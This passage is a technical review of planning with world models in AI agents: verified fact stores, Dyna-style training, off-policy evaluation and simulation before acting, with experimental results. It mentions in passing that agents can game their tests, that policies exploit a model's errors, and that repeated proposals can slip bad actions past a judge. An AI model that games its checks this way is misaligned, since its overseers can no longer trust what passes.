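This strictness creates a difficulty that Qu does not address. If a plan requires the second invoice to be unpaid, the verifier must reject it, because in the table that fact is only in the belief store. The published algorithm has no step for looking up a fact that the agent has already simulated, so the agent would have to learn it by chance from another query, derive it from known facts, or start planning again. A wrong prediction can also eliminate the only good plan.

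### What the theorem guarantees

Qu proves a lower limit on the chance that a plan is feasible once the agent has committed to it:

P(feasible) ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

Each e is the chance that a particular one of the n facts the agent grounded after the start is wrong. The verifier reads only grounded facts and, by assumption, never approves an infeasible plan when those facts are correct. An approved plan can therefore fail only if at least one grounded fact is wrong. The chance of that is at most the sum of the facts' separate chances of being wrong, since adding them counts any overlap more than once. Errors in the belief store do not appear in the sum because the verifier never reads that store.

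With three queried facts, each with a 2% error rate, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 1 − 0.06 = 94%, even if the errors aren't independent. If an agent instead relied on five independent predictions, each 90% likely to be true, all five would be true only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Most of this difference arises because looking is more accurate than predicting, not because the agent keeps two stores. Five queried facts that were each wrong 10% of the time would guarantee only a 50% probability that the plan is feasible.

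The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It assumes that everything in the initial observation was correct, and the sum covers every fact the agent has picked up since then, including ones the plan doesn't need. With 50 facts at 2% each, the sum would reach 100% and there would be no guarantee.

The error rate that matters is the rate among the facts behind committed plans, which can be far higher than the rate across all lookups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs of equal invoices contain a true duplicate, and a lookup is wrong 2% of the time. It correctly reports 49 of the duplicates, but it also reports 19 of the other 950 pairs as duplicates. If the agent cancels an invoice whenever the lookup reports a duplicate, 19 of its 68 cancellations (28%) are based on a wrong report.

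Predictions can also get back in through the verifier, which has to work out what each action would do in order to judge whether a plan reaches the goal. *Teaching LLMs to Ask* (Qu, 2026) describes an earlier method, which AEC builds on, where the language model itself writes down the expected effects of each action. If the model writes that cancelling an invoice has no effect on the next delivery, the verifier treats that as true even if it is wrong. The theorem rules out such errors only by assuming that the verifier is sound.

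### What the tests found

Qu tested AEC on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. Its success rate was 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, the strongest earlier agent, and 74% for ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and acting. These figures match the average success rates across six kinds of task, and AEC's lead of 0.4 points over WALL-E 2.0 is equivalent to about half a task out of 134. AEC also uses a version of WALL-E as its world model, which may account for some of its success.

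AEC succeeded in 88% of tasks in its first round and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from its failures. Its success rate was 91% with Llama-3-8B, the smallest language model tested.

Removing parts of the system gives more useful evidence. Without the verifier, the failure rate rose from 2% to 9%, and the agent had to plan again six times instead of three. When Qu instead removed the rule for choosing between querying and simulating, the failure rate was 4% and the agent planned again five times. The verifier clearly helped on these tasks, but removing it removes both the requirement for grounded facts and the test of the plan's logic, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping predictions out.

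It is also unclear how much the predictions save. Qu lists a version that looks up every unknown fact, the natural comparison, but gives no results for it. The abstract claims fewer rounds of replanning than rival agents need, but the results include no replanning figures for the rivals.

A second test used ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. AEC scored 61.4 on familiar kinds of task and 58.6 on unfamiliar ones, against 60.1 and 54.8 for the best rival. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if grounded facts help most where predictions are poor. However, the methods section describes this test as "planned" and leaves the details for later, while the abstract and results present it as done. Qu's submission record lists only one version, from 3 February 2026, so no later version resolves the contradiction. These scores therefore deserve less weight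 than those from ALFWorld.

### Hard cases

A query can change the world. The robot has to open a cupboard to find out what is in it, and the agent may have to ask Norvik whether an invoice is a duplicate, which might lead Norvik to withdraw the invoice or send a new one. Qu allows for this by adding whatever else the query reveals to the grounded store. But a query can also have effects that the agent doesn't see, and these leave wrong facts in the store. AEC therefore keeps records separate, but not effects. A company that wants both kinds of separation has to limit the agent to queries that only read, or treat a question to a supplier as an action that needs its own check.

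Facts in the grounded store also go out of date, and AEC gives them no expiry date. It plans again if an action fails unexpectedly or an observation contradicts the plan, but that may be too late to stop a payment. The theorem still holds if each error rate includes the chance that the fact has changed since the agent looked. If a lookup is wrong 2% of the time and another 5% of records change before the agent acts, then with three such facts the guarantee falls from 94% to 79%.

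*LedgerAgent*'s ledger raised the success rate of three models in airline and retail tasks. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also change the shared records, the single-attempt success rate fell for all three, in one case from 90.8% to 76.5%. Stale facts may have contributed to this drop, because the agent has to read a record again after its own changes but isn't notified when the customer changes one. They may not be the main cause, though. Nearly all the failures in telecom tasks were required actions that the agent never took, and with the ledger, two of the three models solved more tasks four times out of four than they did without it.

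Preconditions that nobody listed are a harder problem. If the plan to cancel requires only that the supplier and the amount match, the verifier will approve it without any evidence about deliveries. In *Teaching LLMs to Ask*, Qu withheld some of the requirements of recipes and how-to tasks and let the agent ask a simulated user who always answered truthfully. A verifier had to approve each plan, yet 14.9% of the how-to plans and 5.8% of the recipe plans still used unavailable tools or ingredients. The rates were 26.0% and 15.7% for the best competing method, which asked questions but had no verifier. Qu acknowledges that the method can miss constraints when the language model fails to describe the preconditions correctly.

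Models have also been poor at working out what to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models logic and planning problems that had missing information, along with a list of questions to choose from. The best models of early 2025 picked the right question only 40% to 50% of the time, and on the planning problems they rarely chose "not sure" even when it was an option. Newer models may do better, but a grounded store cannot help with a question the agent never asks. The method of Oh and colleagues addresses this more directly by having the agent list ways its action might be wrong.

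Some goals don't reduce to facts that are true or false. Qu gives the example of a plan to make a toy car from a wooden table, where the car must be "safe for children". The planner represents this goal as a single value, satisfied or not, but somebody still has to decide how sharp an edge may be. Qu notes that safety margins, chance effects and vague success criteria are hard to express in this form. A company could turn part of such a goal into a rule, such as allowing the agent to cancel an invoice only after Norvik has confirmed the duplicate in writing. Somebody would still have to judge whether a cancellation would damage the company's relationship with Norvik, and storing that judgement as a grounded fact would make it look more certain than it is.

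## Learning from imagined experience and testing the result on recorded data

Active Epistemic Control checks one plan against a list of facts. A policy is harder to check because it chooses an action in every situation the agent might meet, including ones nobody has listed. Policies are also usually trained, which takes many attempts. The agent can make fewer real attempts by practising on experience that a world model generates.

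Most research on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agents are mainly simulated robots and game players, so even their "real" environment is often a computer program. An agent generates imagined experience from its own model of that environment.

### How Dyna-Q works

Dyna-Q is the classic member of Sutton's Dyna family. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, the name reflects its combination of Dyna with Q-learning, a method that learns only from real experience. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Its policy is mostly to choose the action with the highest estimate. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor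 Models*, set out the original algorithm as a loop:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates its value estimate with the formula below.
3. It updates its model with what happened.
4. It makes n further updates from simulated transitions. For each one, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, gets a predicted reward and next state from the model, and applies the same formula.

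Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor through cells 1, 2 and 3 to a charger, where it receives a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first walk changes only the estimate for moving on from cell 3, which rises to 0.5. Without simulation, the robot would need a second walk to raise the estimate for cell 2 and a third to raise the estimate for cell 1. With Dyna-Q, it can simulate the step from cell 2 to cell 3, which raises the estimate for cell 2 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. A simulated step from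 cell 1 to cell 2 then raises the estimate for cell 1 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225 ≈ 0.10. After one walk and two simulated steps, the robot has a positive estimate for moving towards the charger from every cell.

If the model is just a table of what happened, simulating a step in a corridor like this amounts to replaying it. Later versions use a neural network, which can also predict transitions the agent has never experienced. The agent can learn something new from those predictions, but they can be wrong.

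### What the agent gains

The main benefit of learning from imagined experience is speed. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which became the standard modern version of Dyna. MBPO trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, uses them to generate many short rollouts, and trains the policy on these. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the method it builds on, did after 3 million. A one-legged robot learned to hop in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time.

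An agent can also learn behaviour that does not appear in its recordings. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took recordings of a simulated two-legged robot that had learned to run, and changed the reward to favour jumping while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. A policy trained on imagined experience scored 4,017 on average, without practising in the real environment. The best method that learned from the recordings without a model scored 1,070.

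### How imagined experience misleads

The update formula copies part of the next state's value into the current state's value. If the model predicts a next state that cannot occur, the agent copies a value that no real experience has corrected. Aminmansour and colleagues call this a hallucinated value.

The effect appeared in BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. The agent's model of the grid was perfect except that it allowed steps into the border. All value estimates started at 1, which is also the reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, an imagined step into the border looks worth 0.9, the same as a step to a cell next to the goal. Real visits can't correct the border's value because the agent can never get there.

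Three versions of Dyna that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states soon stopped improving and kept heading for the border. Two versions that ran the model backwards collected far more reward. They started from a state the agent had visited and simulated what might have led to it, so an impossible state could receive a value but could not affect the value of a real state.

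The researchers designed BorderWorld to produce this failure, and their results on three standard tasks were more mixed. With models learned from data, the three vulnerable versions did worse than ordinary Q-learning on two tasks, but two of the versions did better on the third. Updating the model during training did not reliably solve the problem. If a hallucinated value is too high, the agent may discover the mistake, but if it is too low, the agent stays away and never gets the experience that would correct it.

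Errors also compound over a rollout. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step produces a correct 50-step rollout 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, if its errors are independent. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the next state, one step at a time, in three small simulated worlds with known rules. All 24 of its 20-step rollouts contained at least one error. They used small models that run on consumer hardware, so stronger ones would probably go longer without an error.

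When a language model instead wrote the rules of each world as a program, and the researchers tested that program before using it, all 24 rollouts were exact. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a program is right: when a weaker model wrote the code, every program passed and none was correct in all cases. The approach also requires rules that somebody can write down. A program can predict what a cancellation does to the invoice agent's accounts, but not how Norvik will react.

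A rollout that gets a robot's position slightly wrong can still be useful for training. Errors do more damage when training steers the policy towards them. Suppose a model predicts the profit from 100 actions that would all earn nothing, with typical errors of about €10 in either direction. The best-looking action will appear to earn about €25, and a policy that maximises predicted profit will choose it. Agents that game their tests benefit from mistakes in a similar way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that exploiting a model's errors can lead to "catastrophic failures".

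### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

Two remedies from 2019 and 2020 still shape most later designs. One of them, MBPO, keeps rollouts short and starts each one from a state the agent has actually visited. Errors have little time to build up, and the many starting points still cover the whole task.

Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far such rollouts can overstate a policy's return, meaning its total discounted reward. It simplifies to:

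true return ≥ predicted return − (2R / (1 − γ)) · [γᵏ·δ / (1 − γ) + k·ε]

Here k is the number of simulated steps in each rollout, and R is the largest possible reward per step. δ is the policy change, which measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. ε is the model's error per step under the new policy. Adding a simulated step reduces the first term in the brackets by γᵏ·δ, because less of the experience comes from the old policy, but increases the second by ε. Longer rollouts therefore help only while γᵏ·δ is greater than ε. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε is 0.11, it is best not to use the model.

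The formula works as a guide to rollout length but not as a guarantee. If the largest reward is 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, yet the formula subtracts almost 2,000 in the 11-step example. Under an earlier version, which used only the model's error on the old policy's data, the best rollout length was always zero steps. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how accurate its predictions remained as the policy changed.

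In tests with the hopping robot, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps. One-step rollouts alone kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. With short rollouts, predicted and real returns were closely correlated, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model.

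The other remedy is for agents that have only a fixed set of records and can't collect new experience to correct the model. MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is unsure:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

The penalised reward is the predicted reward minus λu, where u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets how heavily it counts. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 12 for one action, with an uncertainty of 5, and 9 for another, with an uncertainty of 1. If λ is 1, the penalised rewards are 7 and 8, so the policy favours the second action. The agent can still take a risk when the predicted gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

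Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised return never exceeds its true return if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and λ is set accordingly. In practice, nobody has such a u, so they used the largest spread that any of several models predicted and set λ by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the more general approach of measuring how much the models disagree. But models that learned from the same log may share a mistake. If every pair of equal invoices in the log was a true duplicate, the models would agree that the next pair is a duplicate too, and the penalty would be small even if they were wrong.

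MOPO scored higher than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recorded robot data, and came first among all the methods tested on six. It fell furthest behind the best method on recordings of the hopping robot that included expert runs. There it scored 23.7, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while a policy that imitated the recordings scored 111.9. MBPO averaged 56.0, so the penalty may have lowered the score in this case, although scores varied widely between runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later took the penalty beyond simulation, adapting it to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

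### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to look for diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game itself.

First, the world model learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, and finally practised inside the world model. Each imagined game began from a recorded moment, and training kept the agent's policy close to the one it had learned by imitation, which made it harder for the agent to drift into situations where the model was unreliable. The researchers also trained the model's predictions on ordinary play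 instead of selected successful moments, because a model that has seen mostly successes predicts success too often.

They then tested the agent in 1,000 real hour-long games. The table compares it with versions trained only to imitate the players, either from scratch or starting from the trained world model.

| Item obtained (% of games) | Imitation from scratch | Imitation starting from the world model | After practice in the world model |
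|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Imagined practice helped considerably with the hard items but made little difference to the easy ones. For the iron pickaxe, though, it contributed less (12.1 percentage points) than learning to predict the game did (16.3 points). The agent obtained diamonds in only seven of the 1,000 games.

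A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model used only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. An earlier agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), did practise in the real game, and every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. The comparison is not quite fair, because that agent had simpler controls and could read its inventory directly.

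### Where Dyna-style training fails

MBPO's success depends heavily on which tasks are used to test it. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared it with SAC on two collections of simulated robot tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO learned faster than SAC on the six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection on which it had become known. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it never became better than a random policy, while SAC learned normally. A second Dyna-style method failed on the same six tasks.

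A bad model was only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true physics on six tasks, MBPO improved, but on four of them it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. MBPO also made 20 updates per real step, compared with SAC's one, and training this heavily can leave a network less able to learn anything new. Periodically resetting the networks helped on three tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most.

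A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced much of the failure to two ordinary design choices. MBPO's model learns to predict states and rewards together, and on the failing tasks their scales were so different that the model failed to learn the rewards and predicted values near zero. Since 95% of the training data was simulated, the policy learned that none of its actions earned much reward. Such underestimates are as damaging as the overestimates that a policy can exploit. The model also predicted changes in the state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions less reliable on these tasks. MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up counted as failures, but only when both faults were corrected.

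Measuring uncertainty did not solve the problem. The researchers tested two methods on a task where a humanoid robot must stand up. One filtered out uncertain predictions and penalised uncertain rewards. The other, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), ends rollouts where the model becomes too uncertain. Neither learned anything useful until the researchers corrected the underlying model. This was only one task, but it shows that an uncertainty penalty does not always make up for a badly trained model.

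### Testing a policy on logged data

Hafner and colleagues measured how often their policy obtains diamonds by letting it play 1,000 games. A failed game does no harm, but a company can't let a new policy make 1,000 payments to see how many go wrong. Running the policy in the world model it was trained in can't replace such a test, because, as Schwoebel and colleagues point out, a learned simulator's errors carry over into the score.

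Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The standard method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. For tasks with a single decision, the estimate is:

V = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)] · rᵢ

In record i of n, the old policy chose action aᵢ in state sᵢ with probability μ(aᵢ|sᵢ) and received reward rᵢ. The new policy would have chosen the same action with probability π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

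Suppose the invoice agent handles each unclear invoice by either emailing the supplier (A) or comparing the invoice with the delivery notes (B). The agent succeeds if it settles the matter the same day. Until now, it has chosen A with probability 0.8, and the new policy would choose each action with probability 0.5.

| Action | Times in log | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
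| A | 80 | 40 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 30 |

The weighted successes add up to 55, so the new policy has an estimated success rate of 55/100 = 0.55. The old policy succeeded 52 times out of 100, so the new one looks slightly better.

But 12 successes with B are not much evidence. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed deploying a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's performance. Here the standard error is about 0.078, so the approximate 95% lower bound is 0.55 − 1.66 × 0.078 ≈ 0.42. This is below the old policy's 0.52, so the company keeps the old policy. If the true rates are 0.55 and 0.52, the company has rejected a better policy, and it would need about 1,800 records with the same proportions to avoid this error.

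The method also splits the log, using one part to choose the new policy and the other to test it. As in the example of the 100 worthless actions, the policy that looks best on one set of records scores well partly by luck, and testing it on the same records would count that luck again. Repeated testing creates a similar problem. If an agent proposes a new policy every night and none is an improvement, a test at 95% confidence could still approve about 18 a year.

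### What a log cannot test

Importance sampling works poorly for long tasks, because the weight of a record is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose a task requires 20 choices between A and B, with the same probabilities as before. A typical record contains 16 As and four Bs, and its weight is 0.625¹⁶ × 2.5⁴ ≈ 0.02. A record with 12 Bs has a weight of almost 1,400, but it appears only about once in 11,500 tasks. Most logs would contain no such record, so the estimate would usually be too low. If one did appear, it could outweigh thousands of other records. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

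The problem is worse if the new policy never varies its choice. If it always chooses B, any record that contains an A has a weight of zero, and only about one ten-step record in 10 million contains only Bs. Aminmansour and colleagues applied the same principle to simulated experience by cutting off a trajectory where its actions depart from the current policy. A simulator can generate more trajectories to replace the discarded ones, but a company that relies on records of past events can't replace the ones it discards.

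When an action is missing from the log, more records of the same kind don't help. Suppose the new policy chooses A half the time and otherwise uses a third action, C, that the agent has never tried. The formula gives 40 × 0.625 / 100 = 0.25, in effect counting every use of C as a failure, because the log has no records of C to add to the total. The true success rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

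The log also has to contain whatever influenced the old policy's choices. If the agent chose B mainly for easy invoices but the log doesn't record which ones were easy, B will look better than it is. A log from an agent that follows fixed rules is even less useful, since the agent always takes the same action in the same situation.

A company can make future tests possible by having its agent occasionally choose at random between safe actions and record the probability of each choice. For example, the agent could choose between emailing the supplier and reading the delivery notes. The company can't fill the gap in its log about cancelling bills this way, because it isn't safe to cancel a bill that may be genuine.

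## Simulating an action before taking it

The invoice agent's log contains no cancellations, but the agent can simulate one before it acts. Agents built on language models often do this during a task by predicting the result of each available action. Designers call this lookahead. Unlike Dyna-style training, it does not change the model's weights. The agent uses each prediction once, to choose its next action.

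### How lookahead works

At each step, the agent lists a few candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the predictions, and executes the action with the highest score. Often a single language model does all of this. Suppose two invoices for €500 arrive from Norvik on Monday, and the agent considers three actions:

| Candidate action | Predicted outcome | Score (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
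| Cancel the second invoice | The duplicate is gone and Norvik does not object | 8 |
| Open the delivery notes | The notes show one delivery | 6 |
| Pay both invoices | The company pays €500 too much | 2 |

The agent cancels the invoice. As in the overnight simulation, every prediction is based on the assumption that the invoice is a duplicate, so comparing the predictions can't show whether Norvik made two deliveries.

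The best-known early design is WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2025), an agent for websites. It prompted GPT-4o to describe the page that each candidate action would lead to, then to score the descriptions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that this raised the agent's success rate from 26% to 37% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

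WebDreamer used an ordinary language model as its simulator, while Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded web sessions. The text of a web page can run to thousands of tokens, but a click usually changes only a few elements, so they trained the model to describe just the change. A separate program then estimated the value of each predicted outcome. Chen and Chen point out that, in these experiments, a world model that had only been given instructions could make the agent perform worse than it did without simulation, although the same agent chose far better when it saw the true outcomes.

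### Choosing among futures and vetoing an action

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a June 2026 survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes two roles for a world model. As a simulator, it produces possible futures, which the agent compares to choose an action. As a verifier, it checks actions that the agent has already proposed in the usual way.

The simplest verifier is a gate, which lets a proposed action through only if the model predicts success. Other verifiers rank several finished proposals. In programming, for example, a model can write an imagined test report for each of several bug fixes, so that only the most promising fix goes through the slow real tests. Ranking is close to what WebDreamer does, so the two roles are easiest to tell apart when the verifier is a gate.

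WAC (Shen and colleagues, 2026) can also reject all of an agent's candidate actions. Its world model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and a judge rates its confidence in the action and gives reasons. If every rating falls below a threshold, the agent receives the rejected actions with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones. This repeats until an action passes. Li and colleagues report that on VisualWebArena, a test that uses websites with images, WAC consistently beat agents that only rank their candidates.

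A wrong prediction from a simulator can lead the agent to choose a bad action, and the same mistake in a verifier can also block a good one. Sending actions back also gives bad proposals more chances to pass. If a judge wrongly approves one bad action in ten and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing bad actions has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of getting one through within five attempts. The same kind of selection favors policies that exploit errors in a learned model.

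A verifier also has to judge bad proposals accurately, but its training data may contain few of them. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what will happen when an agent runs a machine-learning program. It includes failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on programs with bugs.

### A placebo test for simulation

A simulation may improve an agent's choices for reasons other than its prediction. Earlier studies tested lookahead by removing the simulation, which also removed the text describing each candidate action. In November 2026, Chen and Chen published an experiment that separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of having that text. They kept a planner like WebDreamer's fixed and changed only the note the model read beside each candidate, much as a drug trial compares a medicine with a placebo.

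The experiment used ALFWorld, the text-based household in which Qu tested Active Epistemic Control. It covered 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision had four candidate actions. One was optimal, two others were possible, and one was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A planning program with access to every object's location identified the optimal action. Random guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

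Three open-weight models each wrote their own simulations and rated the candidates from 1 to 9. The table shows their accuracy with no note, then the change in percentage points that each kind of note produced.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
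| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Its own simulations, swapped between candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The true outcome, without the objects it reveals | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| The true outcome, with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

The models used the notes, since true outcomes helped them and false ones hurt them, but their own simulations made no measurable difference.

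One of Llama-8B's decisions shows how a simulation can mislead. The agent has to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It is standing at a garbage can and has just seen the CD there. Without notes, it gives its highest score, 7.34, to taking the CD, which is the right move. It gives 6.82 to "go to garbage can 1", which is useless because the agent is already there. But when the model simulates this useless move, it describes arriving at the garbage can and finding the CD, and the move's score rises to 7.47, above the score for taking the CD. In the real game, the reply to this move is "Nothing happens". Given that reply, the model lowers the score to 5.04.

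Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as successful, compared with 25% for Qwen-27B and 27% for Gemma-31B. The most important part of each prediction was whether the action would work at all. When Chen and Chen corrected only that part, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by just over two points for the others.

The larger models usually recognised impossible actions, but noting them helped little because, even without notes, the models chose an impossible action in only 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions. They also flagged the impossible action more often when the warning was less needed, in more than 80% of the decisions where the model already ranked that action last and about 62% of the others.

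Asking the models to check an action's preconditions before simulating it did not solve the problem either. With this check, Llama-8B described only 32% of impossible actions as successful, but it also described a quarter of the possible ones as failures, and its choices did not improve.

Much of the value of a true outcome comes from facts the model has no way of knowing. For example, a model can't work out what is in a closed drawer by simulating opening it. In the 572 decisions where the best move was to look somewhere new, the true outcome raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

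### Why whole tasks still improved

Chen and Chen also had the two larger models play 134 full games of up to 40 steps each. Here the simulations did help. The table shows the percentage of games completed.

| What the agent did at each step | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Took its first choice, without comparing candidates | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scored candidates without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
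| Scored them with the purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Scored them with its last observation of each destination | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Scored them with its own simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Scored them with the true outcomes | 88.8 | 77.6 |

For Qwen-27B, simulation raised the success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, a gain of 9.0 points. Giving the agent the true outcomes instead did no better. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination, without predicting anything, raised the rate by 6.0 points.

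This is compatible with the first experiment because the model can take in everything relevant to a single decision at once, and half of those decisions came within the first three steps of a game. In a long game, it has to connect each candidate action with something it saw many steps earlier, and a note makes that connection for it. In one game, Qwen-27B had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched 12 shelves, two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same 12 shelves again and failed. With simulations, it tried the armchair, sofa and other likely places, and found the watch in a drawer. Across all the games, the share of moves that went back to a place already visited fell from 39% to 32%.

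The prompts included only the last ten steps, so by the time the agent finished the shelves, the first ones were no longer in the prompt. A note with an old observation may therefore have supplied information missing from the prompt, as well as repeating information still in it.

Simulations can also contain useful guesses. When Qwen-27B imagined finding the target object in a new place and went there, the object was there 32% of the time. Without notes, only 16% of first visits to a place revealed the object. Doubling the chance of success in each search can shorten a whole game considerably. The benefit hardly shows in the first experiment, which counts a choice as correct only if it matches that of a planner who knows where everything is. But the guesses have to be about the right candidate. When the researchers swapped the simulations between candidates, success fell to 76.1%.

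The benefit depends on the baseline. Gemma-31B gained six points over scoring without notes, but scoring without notes had made it worse. With simulations it completed 103 games, one fewer than when it took its first choice, so the extra predicting and scoring did not help that model. Qwen-27B's two-game lead over the version with true outcomes means little because the researchers ran the games only once per condition.

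A higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent can predict the consequences of its actions. If lookahead mostly reminds the agent of what it knows, a designer can get much of the benefit by having the harness look up the agent's last relevant observation, which requires no prediction. A company that wants a warning before a bad payment can't rely on such reminders, because the agent may never have seen the fact that makes the payment wrong.

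### What agents do with a perfect simulator

One response to these results is to build a better simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested how much a perfect simulator would help. They took nine models that can process images and gave each an exact copy of its environment. At each step, the agent could act for real or try an action in the copy first. The tasks were crossing a grid without falling into a hole, finding a location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban.

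| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

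Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and only by one or two points on average. GPT-5 gained most on the grid, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. Six of the other seven models did worse with the copy than without it. Five of the nine models used the copy in fewer than 30% of tasks. The often-repeated figure of less than 1% comes from a separate test, in which some of the models answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to help.

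When Qian and colleagues examined individual cases, they found agents that misread the simulated results, planned repeatedly without acting, or kept repeating the same actions. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, although agents that are already stuck probably run more of them. Forcing the agents to simulate before acting made the results worse. Some agents also simulated only the action they already favoured, which can confirm a mistake but is unlikely to reveal a better alternative.

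The design of the experiment may explain part of the decline. The harness recorded simulated and real outcomes in the same trajectory, with only a tag to tell them apart. An agent that simulates a step to the right and then overlooks the tag will wrongly think it has moved. Even a perfect simulator can't prevent this error, because it comes from poor separation of records. In the published algorithm, simulated steps also counted towards the task's step limit, so the more an agent simulated, the fewer real steps it had left. The researchers did not test separate records or a separate limit, so it isn't clear how much either would have helped.

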